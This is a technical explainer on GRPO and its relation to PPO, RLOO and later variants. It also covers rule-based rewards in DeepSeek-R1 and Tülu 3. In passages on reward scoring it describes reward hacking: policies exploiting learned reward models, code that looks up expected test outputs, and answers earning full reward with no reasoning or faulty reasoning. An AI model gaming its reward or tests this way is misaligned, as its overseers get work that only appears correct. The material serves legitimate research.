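ReMax, from October 2023, gets its baseline from a single extra answer. The policy samples one answer as usual and writes another by always taking the most likely token, and the difference between their rewards is the advantage. Li and colleagues argue that PPO suits language models badly because it was designed for slow, unpredictable environments with frequent rewards. A language model can produce a complete answer quickly, the text changes only by the token just added, and the reward arrives once. ReMax matched or beat PPO in their experiments. For the question with two correct answers out of eight, the methods compare as follows, assuming that the most likely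 answer is wrong:

| Method | Baseline | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReMax | reward of the most likely answer | +1 | 0 |
| RLOO | mean of the other seven | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| Group mean without division | mean of all eight | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | mean of all eight, then division by 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

RLOO also treats the whole answer as one action, where PPO and GRPO treat each token as one. This matters less in practice than it sounds, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If every token has the same advantage and the policy makes one update per batch, both views give the same gradient, apart from GRPO's division by length. A more substantial difference is that RLOO keeps the KL penalty in the reward.

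Ahmadian and colleagues also explained why dropping the value model does little harm. Earlier researchers who found REINFORCE too noisy for language had mostly started from weak or random models. A pre-trained model concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each point, which makes extreme updates less likely. In the PPO runs by Ahmadian's team, the setting with the least bias and the most noise ($\lambda = 1$) worked best. Clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time, and results improved slightly without it.

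RLOO with four samples beat PPO by 10 to 32 percentage points. The largest margin is somewhat suspect because the PPO model's answers on that dataset averaged 16.5 tokens and RLOO's averaged 60.6, which suggests that something went wrong in the PPO run. But the RLOO paper's conclusion that PPO includes components language models rarely need agrees with what Li and colleagues had found independently, and it applies to GRPO as much as to RLOO.

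### What DeepSeek took over and what it changed

| Part of GRPO | Label | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped probability ratio | inherited | PPO, 2017 |
| Mean reward of several answers as baseline | adapted | Kool and colleagues, 2019 |
| Division by the standard deviation for each question | new | PPO programs often rescale advantages over a whole batch |
| KL penalty against a reference model | inherited | Jaques and colleagues, 2017; Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 |
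| Placing that penalty in the loss, with Schulman's estimator | adapted | KL variant of PPO, 2017; Schulman, 2020 |
| Scores for single reasoning steps | adapted | Math-Shepherd, 2023 |
| Retraining the reward model between rounds | adapted | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 |

The only entry marked as new is modest, and some later researchers consider it a mistake. The KL variant of PPO already had a penalty in the loss, but that penalty measured the distance from the policy that generated the batch, not from a fixed model. Math-Shepherd is a method for scoring reasoning steps without human labels, and several of its authors also wrote *DeepSeekMath*, so DeepSeek was partly building on its own researchers' work.

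The central idea, a baseline made from other answers to the same question, had been published almost five years earlier. *DeepSeekMath* cites neither Kool and colleagues nor ReMax, and it could hardly have cited *Back to Basics*, which came out in the same month. The missing citations don't establish whether DeepSeek's researchers knew the earlier work. The paper presents GRPO as a simplification of PPO, and someone who starts from PPO, finds that the value model takes too much memory and compute, and asks what it is for can arrive at a group average without having read about route planning. Independent discovery is also more plausible because two teams published nearly the same method for language models within weeks of each other. The author list of *DeepSeek-R1* credits Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and first implementing it, and Peiyi Wang and Runxin Xu with later refinements.

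## Whether GRPO works better than PPO, and the faults found in it

GRPO needs less memory than PPO, but in the public comparisons the models it trains are little or no better than those trained with a well-configured PPO. This makes it doubtful that the algorithm explains R1's success. Since R1 appeared, researchers have found several faults in GRPO, and DeepSeek has corrected some of them.

### DeepSeek's own comparison

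An appendix to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two algorithms directly. DeepSeek used each to train a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for any one token, on the MATH benchmark. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when its $\lambda$ was 0.95, the default in most open-source PPO programs, but nearly as well when $\lambda$ was 1.0.

This setting probably matters so much because $\lambda$ controls how much of the final reward reaches earlier tokens in generalized advantage estimation. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, the final reward has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, for a token 100 places before the end of an answer. Nearly everything the policy learns about that token comes from the value model's predictions, which DeepSeek argues are poor for long reasoning. With $\lambda$ at 1.0, the reward reaches every token at full weight and the value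 model only supplies a baseline.

DeepSeek concludes that tuned PPO can perform comparably to GRPO, but that the tuning takes extra computation. GRPO has no $\lambda$ to set wrongly, which is a practical advantage that final scores don't show. A team that tried PPO with default settings could easily have decided that reinforcement learning doesn't work on long answers.

### Ordinary PPO on the same base model

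*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested PPO on a larger model. The team, from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba that DeepSeek had also trained in the same way as R1-Zero. They used PPO with $\lambda = 1$, a clip ratio of 0.2, a separate value model and no KL penalty. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

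| Benchmark | DeepSeek's R1-Zero training (GRPO) | Open-Reasoner-Zero (PPO) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 48.1% |
| MATH500 | 91.6% | 92.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 55.5% |

These margins are too small to show that PPO is better. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 1.1 percentage points is a third of a problem. The two runs also used different training questions, and Hu and colleagues finished theirs with 100 steps on about 13,000 problems that their model had mostly failed. The result does show that a model of this size can reach R1-Zero-style performance without GRPO.

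Hu and colleagues also say that their model needed only a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model. But each of their steps used 8,192 answers, so 1,200 steps used about 9.8 million. The full-size R1-Zero used 512 answers per step. If DeepSeek kept that batch size for the 32-billion-parameter model, ten times as many steps would have used about 6 million answers, and PPO would have needed more data than GRPO.

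The team also tested $\lambda$, and its results agree with DeepSeek's. At 1.0 the training reward rose quickly and settled at about 0.8, while at 0.95 it rose slowly and fluctuated. In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues had also found that 1.0 worked better on summaries and chat answers.

A well-trained value model may still be worth using. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, mention VAPO, which trains the value model in advance and adjusts $\lambda$ to the length of the answer. VAPO outperformed GRPO and one of GRPO's successors.

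Khatri and colleagues' own experiments, at Meta and several universities, took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. For each method, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve of accuracy against computation to estimate the accuracy it would approach with unlimited computation and how efficiently it would get there. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers reached the length limit. None of the recipes had a value model, which PPO uses, so the study is informative about GRPO's successors but doesn't show whether GRPO works better than PPO.

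*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) included PPO in a smaller experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model. On hard problems, sampling more answers per question improved PPO's results for the same total number of answers, as it did for GRPO. So the benefit does not come only from a more accurate group average. A larger sample probably also helps because it more often contains a correct answer to learn from.

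DeepSeek has not published a comparison at R1's full size of 671 billion parameters, where the value model would need the most memory and compute and its predictions might be better or worse. On the available evidence, GRPO reduced the memory and compute needed for training and made it easier to set up, but was not necessary for the result. Lambert says more generally that data matters more than anything else in this kind of training.

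### Long wrong answers

GRPO's 2024 formula averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over the group. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that this creates a length bias. If two wrong answers of 500 and 5,000 tokens both have an advantage of −0.58, each token of the short answer gets a push of −0.00116 and each token of the long one −0.000116. The policy can therefore reduce the penalty per token by making wrong answers longer. For correct answers the bias favors short ones, which get a stronger positive push per token.

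Under GRPO, wrong answers keep getting longer even after accuracy has nearly stopped improving. R1-Zero's answers also grew steadily during training. DeepSeek presented this growth as the model learning to think for longer, but Liu and colleagues argue that some of it may come from GRPO's formula.

Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), a proposed repair, divides by a constant such as the maximum answer length instead of each answer's own length, and drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, answers grew along with the reward under both algorithms. Once the reward rose more slowly, answers kept growing under GRPO but mostly stopped under Dr. GRPO. On the benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter and its accuracy was about the same, so the repair saves computation more than it improves reasoning. Some growth remained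 without the bias, so longer answers were probably also useful.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the diagnosis with a different training method. Models trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than those trained only on correct ones. The strength of the bias in practice is less clear. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias is mild because the contributions from right and wrong answers roughly balance within a GRPO step.

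The bias also occurs in PPO code. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source PPO programs, including the one behind Open-Reasoner-Zero, and all five divided by answer length, although PPO's formula does not. Some of this code was older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues suspect that the practice came from pre-training, where texts fill a fixed-length window and dividing by the length is harmless. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* has no such division, and without the training code nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether R1 had the bias.

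Qiying Yu and colleagues published a different fix, DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), in 2025. DAPO adds up the terms for all tokens in a group and divides by the group's total number of tokens, so every token counts equally. But *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training a trillion-parameter model, blames this kind of token-level averaging for making the model's answers longer, even on simple questions it already got right on the first attempt. The observation does not isolate the averaging as the cause.

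### Too much weight on very hard and very easy questions

Liu and colleagues also object to dividing by the standard deviation. If one answer out of 16 is correct, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 3.87. When half the answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.0.

These numbers exaggerate the effect, because the question with one correct answer has only one answer receiving the large push. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out what a whole group contributes. For right-or-wrong rewards, let $\sigma$ be the group's standard deviation, let $\bar s_+$ be the average direction in parameter space that makes the correct answers more likely, and let $\bar s_-$ be the same for the wrong ones. GRPO's update for the question is

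$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

if clipping and the KL penalty play no part. Without the division the factor is $\sigma^2$.

| Correct answers out of 16 | GRPO's advantage for a correct answer | Size of the update with division ($\sigma$) | Size without division ($\sigma^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

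An evenly split question has the most influence under GRPO. The question with one success has about half as much, compared with about a quarter if GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO therefore gives more weight to questions the model almost always fails or almost always solves than a method that maximizes the average success rate $p$ would. With very large groups, GRPO maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, so an improvement from 5% to 6% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%.

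To see how much this matters on real questions, Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Questions that the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would get 13.9% of the total update without division and 24.7% with it. Those figures assume very large groups. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because in many of the groups for these questions the answers were all right or all wrong.

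Whether the extra weight does harm depends on whether the rare successes are worth repeating. In the same simulation, GRPO raised the hardest quarter of questions to a success rate of 99%, compared with 88% without division. But each simulated question had its own one-parameter policy, and a correct answer was always worth repeating, whereas in real training a correct answer can be a fluke. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained models on single problems using RLVR, which is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Hard problems sometimes helped, but many made the model worse than before training. In one case the model answered a geometry problem with "40", gave no reasoning, and earned the full reward. Normalization amplifies this kind of answer. Training on easy and medium problems together also produced better results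 than training on the full set.

These experiments changed the questions but kept GRPO's normalization, so they are better evidence against training on very hard questions than against dividing by the standard deviation. Khatri and colleagues tested the division directly by comparing each question's standard deviation, the whole batch's, and no division at all. The three performed similarly, and they chose the batch version, which was marginally better. The difficulty bias does follow from the mathematics, but on this evidence it is a minor fault.

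### Groups with no signal

Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong give the policy no training signal, and they are common. In Bay and Yearick's calculation for Big-Math, they make up 44% of groups of eight, 32% of groups of 16 and 17% of groups of 64. About 11% of the problems would give no signal at any of these sizes, because the Llama model had solved them in either none or all of 64 attempts.

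As the policy improves, more groups contain only correct answers, so a batch of the same size provides less to learn from. These groups add nothing to the sum of the updates but still count in the average, which shrinks the step by an amount that varies from batch to batch.

DAPO discards these groups and samples new questions until the batch is full. This keeps the amount of signal steady but requires more answers, 3.5 times as many in Bay and Yearick's simulation. Khatri and colleagues got a higher performance ceiling from a method that uses less compute, which drops these groups and averages over the remaining ones. They gained more by permanently removing any question the policy had solved at least 90% of the time. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) likewise found that leaving out groups with identical rewards made GRPO more stable.

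### Clipping and the loss of diversity

Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on whatever already works. The policy's answers become more alike, which researchers call entropy collapse, and eventually the group contains few alternatives to compare. Clipping can make this worse because it restrains unlikely tokens more than likely ones. With a clip ratio of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% stops receiving any upward push once it reaches 1.2%, while a token at 90% never reaches its limit, which would be 108%.

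DAPO sets the upper clipping limit separately and raises it from 0.2 to 0.28. This became a common default, and Khatri and colleagues included a version of it in their starting recipe. They found that the upper limit affected the best performance a run could reach, whereas most settings only affected how fast the run approached that level. Performance rose as they loosened the limit, then fell past the best range.

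Diversity predicts progress less reliably than this account implies. When Khatri and colleagues trained with batches of 768 and 2,048 answers, entropy fell almost identically in both runs, but the model trained with the larger batch did much better on outside benchmarks.

Two other successors change the clipping more radically. In CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, a token whose ratio passes the limit continues to influence training. The program caps the ratio, treats the capped number as a fixed weight, and multiplies the token's ordinary policy gradient by it. If $w$ is the ratio and $c$ the cap, each token contributes

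$$\min(w, c)\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$$

GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses one ratio for the whole answer, just as the reward is given for the whole answer. Clipping then keeps or drops entire answers. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, GSPO therefore clips a much larger share of tokens than GRPO does and strengthens the length bias.

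In Khatri and colleagues' first tests, both CISPO and GSPO had a much higher ceiling than DAPO's loss. The researchers preferred CISPO, which gave nearly the same results with caps of 4, 5 and 8, while some GSPO runs broke down partway through. CISPO's advantage over DAPO's loss shrank once they combined it with their other improvements. When they put DAPO's loss back into the finished recipe, the ceiling stayed about the same and training became somewhat less efficient.

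One of the largest gains in the study came from computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, a change unrelated to the choice of algorithm. Programs that generate answers and programs that train the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which corrupts the ratio. The higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. This gain also mostly disappeared in the finished recipe for the 8-billion-parameter model, but not for a larger one. A badly matched pair of programs could easily make a sound algorithm look poor.

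### DeepSeek's corrections

In December 2025 DeepSeek published two relevant repairs of its own in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a later model. One adds the correction factor that was missing from GRPO's KL estimate, the ratio $w$ between the token's current probability and its probability when sampled:

$$D = w\,(\rho - \log\rho - 1)$$

As before, $\rho$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's.

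If the optimizer also differentiates through $w$, this correction fixes the gradient too. If the policy has made a token 100 times as likely as the reference model did, then at the first step on a batch the original formula pulls it back with a strength of $0.99\beta$, already close to its maximum. With the correction, the strength is $\beta \log 100$, or $4.6\beta$, and it keeps growing as the token becomes more likely relative to the reference model, as it does in the InstructGPT recipe.

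Other teams had solved the problem by removing the penalty. Hu and colleagues got their best results without it, Liu and colleagues assumed no penalty in their analysis, and Khatri and colleagues left it out. The penalty was originally meant in part to keep the policy where a learned reward model is reliable, which is unnecessary when a program checks answers against a known solution.

DeepSeek's other repair is to ignore a wrong answer during training if earlier updates on the same batch have changed its probability too much since it was sampled. Correct answers stay in regardless. The comparison uses the probabilities from the program that generated the text, so it also detects the numerical mismatch that Khatri and colleagues addressed with higher precision. DeepSeek reports that this repair stabilized some training runs.

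### R1's clip ratio of 10

For the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set the clip ratio $\epsilon$ to 10, fifty times the usual 0.2. The permitted range for the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is then −9 to 11. The lower limit has no effect because the ratio can't be negative. The upper limit takes effect only when a token becomes more than eleven times as likely within one batch, which is impossible for any token that started with a probability above about 9%.

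According to the paper, a lower clip ratio cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while a higher one can make training unstable. A high clip ratio is risky because the push on a token is proportional to the ratio of its new probability to its old one. When that ratio is 5, the push is five times as strong as at the start of the batch. DeepSeek credits Zhibin Gou with proposing the large clip ratio, and Gou, Zhihong Shao and Junxiao Song with showing that it mattered.

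This setting puts R1 closer to CISPO than to standard PPO. For a token with an advantage of +1, the three rules weight the push as follows:

| Ratio | PPO, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | R1, $\epsilon = 10$ | CISPO, cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

R1's rule and CISPO's are identical until the ratio passes 5, so Khatri and colleagues' favourable results for CISPO lend some support to DeepSeek's choice. Their "DeepSeek" recipe did poorly, but it used a clip ratio of 0.2, and this limit strongly affected the ceiling in their own tests of DAPO. The recipe's result is therefore weak evidence about GRPO as DeepSeek ran it for R1.

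All of this assumes one ratio per token. If R1 instead used one ratio per answer, as its printed formula does, that ratio would be the product of all the token ratios. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, an average rise of 0.024% per token would bring the product to 11, and the limit would apply often. The per-token reading is more likely because DeepSeek's explanation refers to cutting off gradients for individual tokens, but the paper does not settle it.

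On that reading, R1's training kept PPO's formula, but clipping did much less to limit how far the policy moved. With 16 steps per batch, the training had to limit that movement mainly in other ways, such as using a low learning rate and training on each answer only once. The clipping setting counts as adapted. GRPO does come from PPO, but calling it a form of PPO is misleading about how it worked in R1.

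The "vanilla PPO" in Open-Reasoner-Zero was in practice REINFORCE with a value model as its baseline. Hu and colleagues updated the policy once per batch, so the clipping never took effect, as in *DeepSeekMath*.

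## Scoring answers by rule rather than with a learned reward model

PPO and GRPO can use rewards from any source. InstructGPT's rewards came from a learned reward model, while R1-Zero's came from programs that compared the final answer with a known solution or ran the model's code against tests.

A reward model can score any kind of answer, even a poem. But its scores are predictions, and a policy that trains against them for long enough learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates. A rule always gives a given answer the same score and is much harder to game, but it needs a task with a checkable result. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, adds that a rule is hard to game only when the thing it measures is also the goal. For example, code that looks up the expected outputs can pass a set of tests without being a correct program.

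### Over-optimizing a reward model

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how reward models fail. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. They then trained a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked the scores it received from both that model and the large one.

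The smaller model's score kept rising. The large model's score rose at first, levelled off and then fell, as the policy found more answers that only the smaller model rated highly. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the large model's score in the reinforcement learning runs roughly followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the true score peaks at about 1.8 when the divergence is 20 and falls to 0.8 when it is 100. Larger reward models and more training comparisons delayed the decline. A KL penalty did not improve the policy's true score at a given divergence from its starting point, so it worked much like stopping training early.

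These exact curves may not hold for human judges, but the general pattern matters a great deal for a run as long as R1-Zero's. That run took 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, about 5.3 million in total, or roughly 20 times as many as InstructGPT's. Because DeepSeek kept replacing the reference model, the KL penalty did not hold the policy near its starting point. A learned reward model would have had to stay accurate on text very unlike its training data. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as the main reason for avoiding one, calling such models "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". Retraining the reward model during the run would also have taken more computation and complicated the process.

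### Published precedents

In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released the GSM8K word problems that DeepSeek later trained on. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a network called a verifier to predict the mark. At test time, the model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. When the model wrote more than 400 solutions, accuracy began to fall because the larger pool contained more wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. The final-answer rule only produced labels for training the verifier, and the model that wrote the solutions did not train on the verifier's scores.

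STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, used no learned scorer. The model writes out its reasoning for each question, a program keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, and the researchers fine-tune the original model on those attempts, then repeat the process. For questions the model gets wrong, they show it the correct answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads to it. STaR is a form of rejection sampling, and Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that it approximates a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

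CodeRL, from Hung Le and colleagues at Salesforce the same year, applied reinforcement learning to programming. A program received a reward of −1 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it ran but failed a test, and +1 if it passed every test. CodeRL also trained a critic to predict these outcomes and used its predictions to assign credit to individual tokens.

In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used GSM8K to compare outcome rewards, which depend on the final answer, with process rewards, which depend on the reasoning steps. Their experiments included reinforcement learning on final answers alone. Both kinds of feedback led to similar final-answer error rates, and outcome feedback needed fewer labels. But models trained only on outcomes more often reached a right answer through faulty reasoning. Step-level feedback, or a reward model that imitated it, reduced the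 share of right answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier results.

Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI took step-level feedback much further in 2023 by training a process reward model on 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to competition problems. When choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, the model picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model that scored outcomes and 69.6% for a majority vote. The team used these models to select answers and did not train the solution-writing model with reinforcement learning, so the results did not show whether a process reward model would stay reliable when a policy was optimized against it.

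### Tülu 3 gives the method a name

In November 2024, two months before R1, a team led by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) published a complete open recipe for post-training in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). They called its last stage "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR), the name most of the field now uses.

The stage came after supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences. It used 29,946 prompts: 7,473 from GSM8K, 7,500 from the MATH benchmark's training set, and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a limit on length. An answer earned 10 if it passed the check and 0 otherwise, minus a KL penalty. Answers that reached the generation length limit without finishing got −10. The stage used PPO with a value model and $\lambda = 0.95$, the setting that later did badly in DeepSeek's comparison.

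| Size of Tülu 3 | GSM8K before → after RLVR | MATH before → after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 84.3% → 87.6% | 42.0% → 43.7% |
| 70 billion | 93.5% → 93.5% | 62.3% → 63.0% |
| 405 billion | 94.2% → 95.5% | 59.9% → 67.3% |

Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to the rule's score. The results became noisier, and the rule alone did better on GSM8K, so they left the reward model's score out. The reward model was still useful because the value model worked best when it started as a copy of the reward model.

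Scoring answers by rule did not prevent over-optimization. When the researchers weakened the KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score across all benchmarks usually fell. Some 8-billion-parameter runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K but tended to do worse on other benchmarks. The grading was accurate in these runs, but the training rewarded only a few of the skills the team cared about.

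Lambert and colleagues called RLVR novel but described it as a simpler form of STaR-like methods and of reinforcement learning from code execution. They credited earlier work in 2024 that had used verifiable rewards for mathematics alone. They extended the method to several skills and made it a stage in training a general assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says researchers now regard this stage as a precursor to reasoning models such as R1.

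### DeepSeek's route to rules alone

Before DeepSeek scored answers purely by rule, it trained a reward model for DeepSeekMath in February 2024 on labels that a rule had produced, much as Cobbe and colleagues had done. It followed Math-Shepherd, which labels a reasoning step by having a model continue from that step several times and checking how often the continuations reach the right answer.

In June 2024 the company made the same choice for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a programming model. It explained that many programming problems had too few tests to catch wrong solutions, so raw test results were a noisy signal, and it expected a reward model trained on those results to be more robust. This is a reasonable argument for using a learned scorer even where a rule exists, but DeepSeek dropped it within months.

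DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, from August 2024, wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. DeepSeek trained the model with GRPO, giving each proof a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not. The model could hardly game this reward, because an accepted proof is a valid proof of the stated theorem.

By December the company was using both rules and a learned reward model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), rules scored answers to mathematics problems with a definite result and to programming problems that could be checked with tests. DeepSeek used rules wherever it could because they are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". For other questions, the reward model judged whether the response matched a free-text reference answer, or judged the response directly if there was no reference, as in creative writing. DeepSeek trained this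 model on examples that included the reasoning behind each score, to make the scores harder to exploit.

R1-Zero then used only rules. The contributor notes in *DeepSeek-R1* credit Junxiao Song, who proposed GRPO, with introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics as well.

### R1-Zero's reward

The reward is the sum of two parts with equal weight:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

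For mathematics, the accuracy part is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The model has to put this answer in a set place, such as a box, so that the program can find it. The format part rewards the model for enclosing its reasoning between markers that open and close the thinking section.

Take the question "What is the sum of the solutions of $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$?", whose answer is 5. If the format part is also worth 1, four possible answers score as follows:

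| Answer | Accuracy | Format | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors into $(x-2)(x-3)$, boxes 5, uses the markers | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Same solution without the markers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Finds 2 and 3, adds them up to 6, uses the markers | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Factors into $(x-1)(x-4)$, boxes 5, uses the markers | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last answer has the wrong solutions, 1 and 4, but they happen to add up to 5. It gets full marks because the rule doesn't check the reasoning, the weakness that Uesato and colleagues had measured.

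If these four answers form a GRPO group, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The first and last answers get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1, so a correct solution without markers is penalized as much as a wrong one with them. The markers matter mainly early in training, because once every answer in a group uses them, the format part adds the same amount to each reward and subtracting the mean removes it.

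### The questions

The choice of reward limited which questions DeepSeek could use. *DeepSeek-R1* lists four sets for reasoning, with about 80,000 questions in total, all in Chinese or English:

| Set | Questions | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | number, expression or equation against the reference |
| Code | 17,000 | results of running tests |
| Science | 22,000 | chosen option |
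| Logic | 15,000 | chosen option or number |

The mathematics problems range from regional contests to international olympiads. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. The code set contains competition problems with hidden tests for correctness and speed. The paper's text also mentions 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects, apparently in addition to the 17,000 in its table.

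Nearly half of the science questions are about chemistry, and most of the others are about biology or physics. Each offers four to eight options, so a random guess is right 12.5% to 25% of the time. With four options and 16 answers per question, a policy that guesses at random will produce at least one correct answer for 99% of questions, and GRPO will then reinforce whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. Over many questions this mostly adds noise to training. Questions with numerical answers add much less because they are harder to guess.

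The logic set mixes brain teasers from the web with generated puzzles, including ciphers, arithmetic games and deductions from a list of clues. DeepSeek made some of the generated puzzles by converting programming exercises into reasoning problems, using the exercises' known inputs and outputs. Generated puzzles are useful because the program that writes them can also supply the answer.

The published question counts do not quite match the training run. At 32 questions per step, 10,400 steps use 332,800 questions. DeepSeek says this was 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions. Either R1-Zero trained on more questions than the table lists, or one of the figures is wrong.

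DeepSeek had an older model write programs to generate test inputs for 7,655 problems from two competition sites that keep their tests private. It discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, then selected tests that caught known incorrect ones. The paper describes this procedure for its fine-tuning data, but similar tests would have worked equally well for reinforcement learning and addressed much of the June 2024 objection that test results were too noisy.

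Rule-based checks also take time to run. DeepSeek's were slow enough that it ran them in parallel with other work to hide the delay. *What Broke & Why* describes such checks as instant and nearly free, which is true of matching a number, but tests for real software projects took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them. The company blames this for R1's small improvement over V3 in software engineering.

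### Inherited rules at a new scale

DeepSeek inherited rule-based scoring from earlier research. More than two years before, Uesato and colleagues had trained models by scoring their final answers, and Le and colleagues had used test results. Tülu 3 had also applied one such method to several kinds of task. DeepSeek's format reward is a small adaptation, since Tülu 3 had already rewarded answers for meeting formal constraints, though it treated meeting them as the task itself, while DeepSeek rewards format in addition to the main task.

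DeepSeek and the Tülu 3 team seem to have arrived at rule-based scoring in parallel, working from the same earlier papers. DeepSeek's theorem prover had used the same kind of reward three months before Tülu 3, and the V3 report of December 2024 already describes an internal version of R1 that generated training data.

DeepSeek took rule-based rewards further than earlier work had. Tülu 3's 70-billion-parameter model trained on 400,000 answers of up to 2,048 tokens each. R1-Zero trained on about 13 times as many, with a limit of 32,768 tokens that DeepSeek later doubled. Tülu 3 gained a few percentage points on most tests, whereas R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME. Both used almost the same kind of reward, so the difference must come mostly from other factors, such as the amount of training, the length allowed for reasoning, the difficulty of the questions and the base model. The survey *Sailing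 by the Stars* (2025) notes that R1's success made rule-based rewards prominent.

### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards and tree search

*DeepSeek-R1* reports two failed attempts to guide the model's reasoning more closely, one of which used process reward models. DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labeling is hard to scale. (DeepSeek's researchers estimated that about 20% of the labels were wrong even in Lightman and colleagues' carefully made set.) A learned process reward also reintroduces reward hacking, for which the paper cites Gao and colleagues. DeepSeek concluded that process reward models are good at picking the best of several answers or guiding a search, but that their benefits don't justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

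In an experiment a year earlier, DeepSeek had found that scoring each step worked better than scoring only the outcome, but that experiment used a small model and short answers. When a model reasons at length and corrects itself, it is unclear whether a false start deserves a penalty, and penalizing every false start may discourage the model from exploring. This could explain the different results, but the paper includes no measurements of the failed runs.

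DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used. The language model divided its answers into marked parts, and a value model estimated which partial answers were worth continuing. DeepSeek trained both models on the solutions this search found, then searched again with the retrained models.

The main obstacle for the search was the number of possible continuations. A chess position usually offers a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of more than 100,000. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could try at each point, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. It also depended on a value model, which was hard to train for the same reason as PPO's. With a value model trained in advance, the search could improve answers at test time, but repeated rounds did not keep improving the models.

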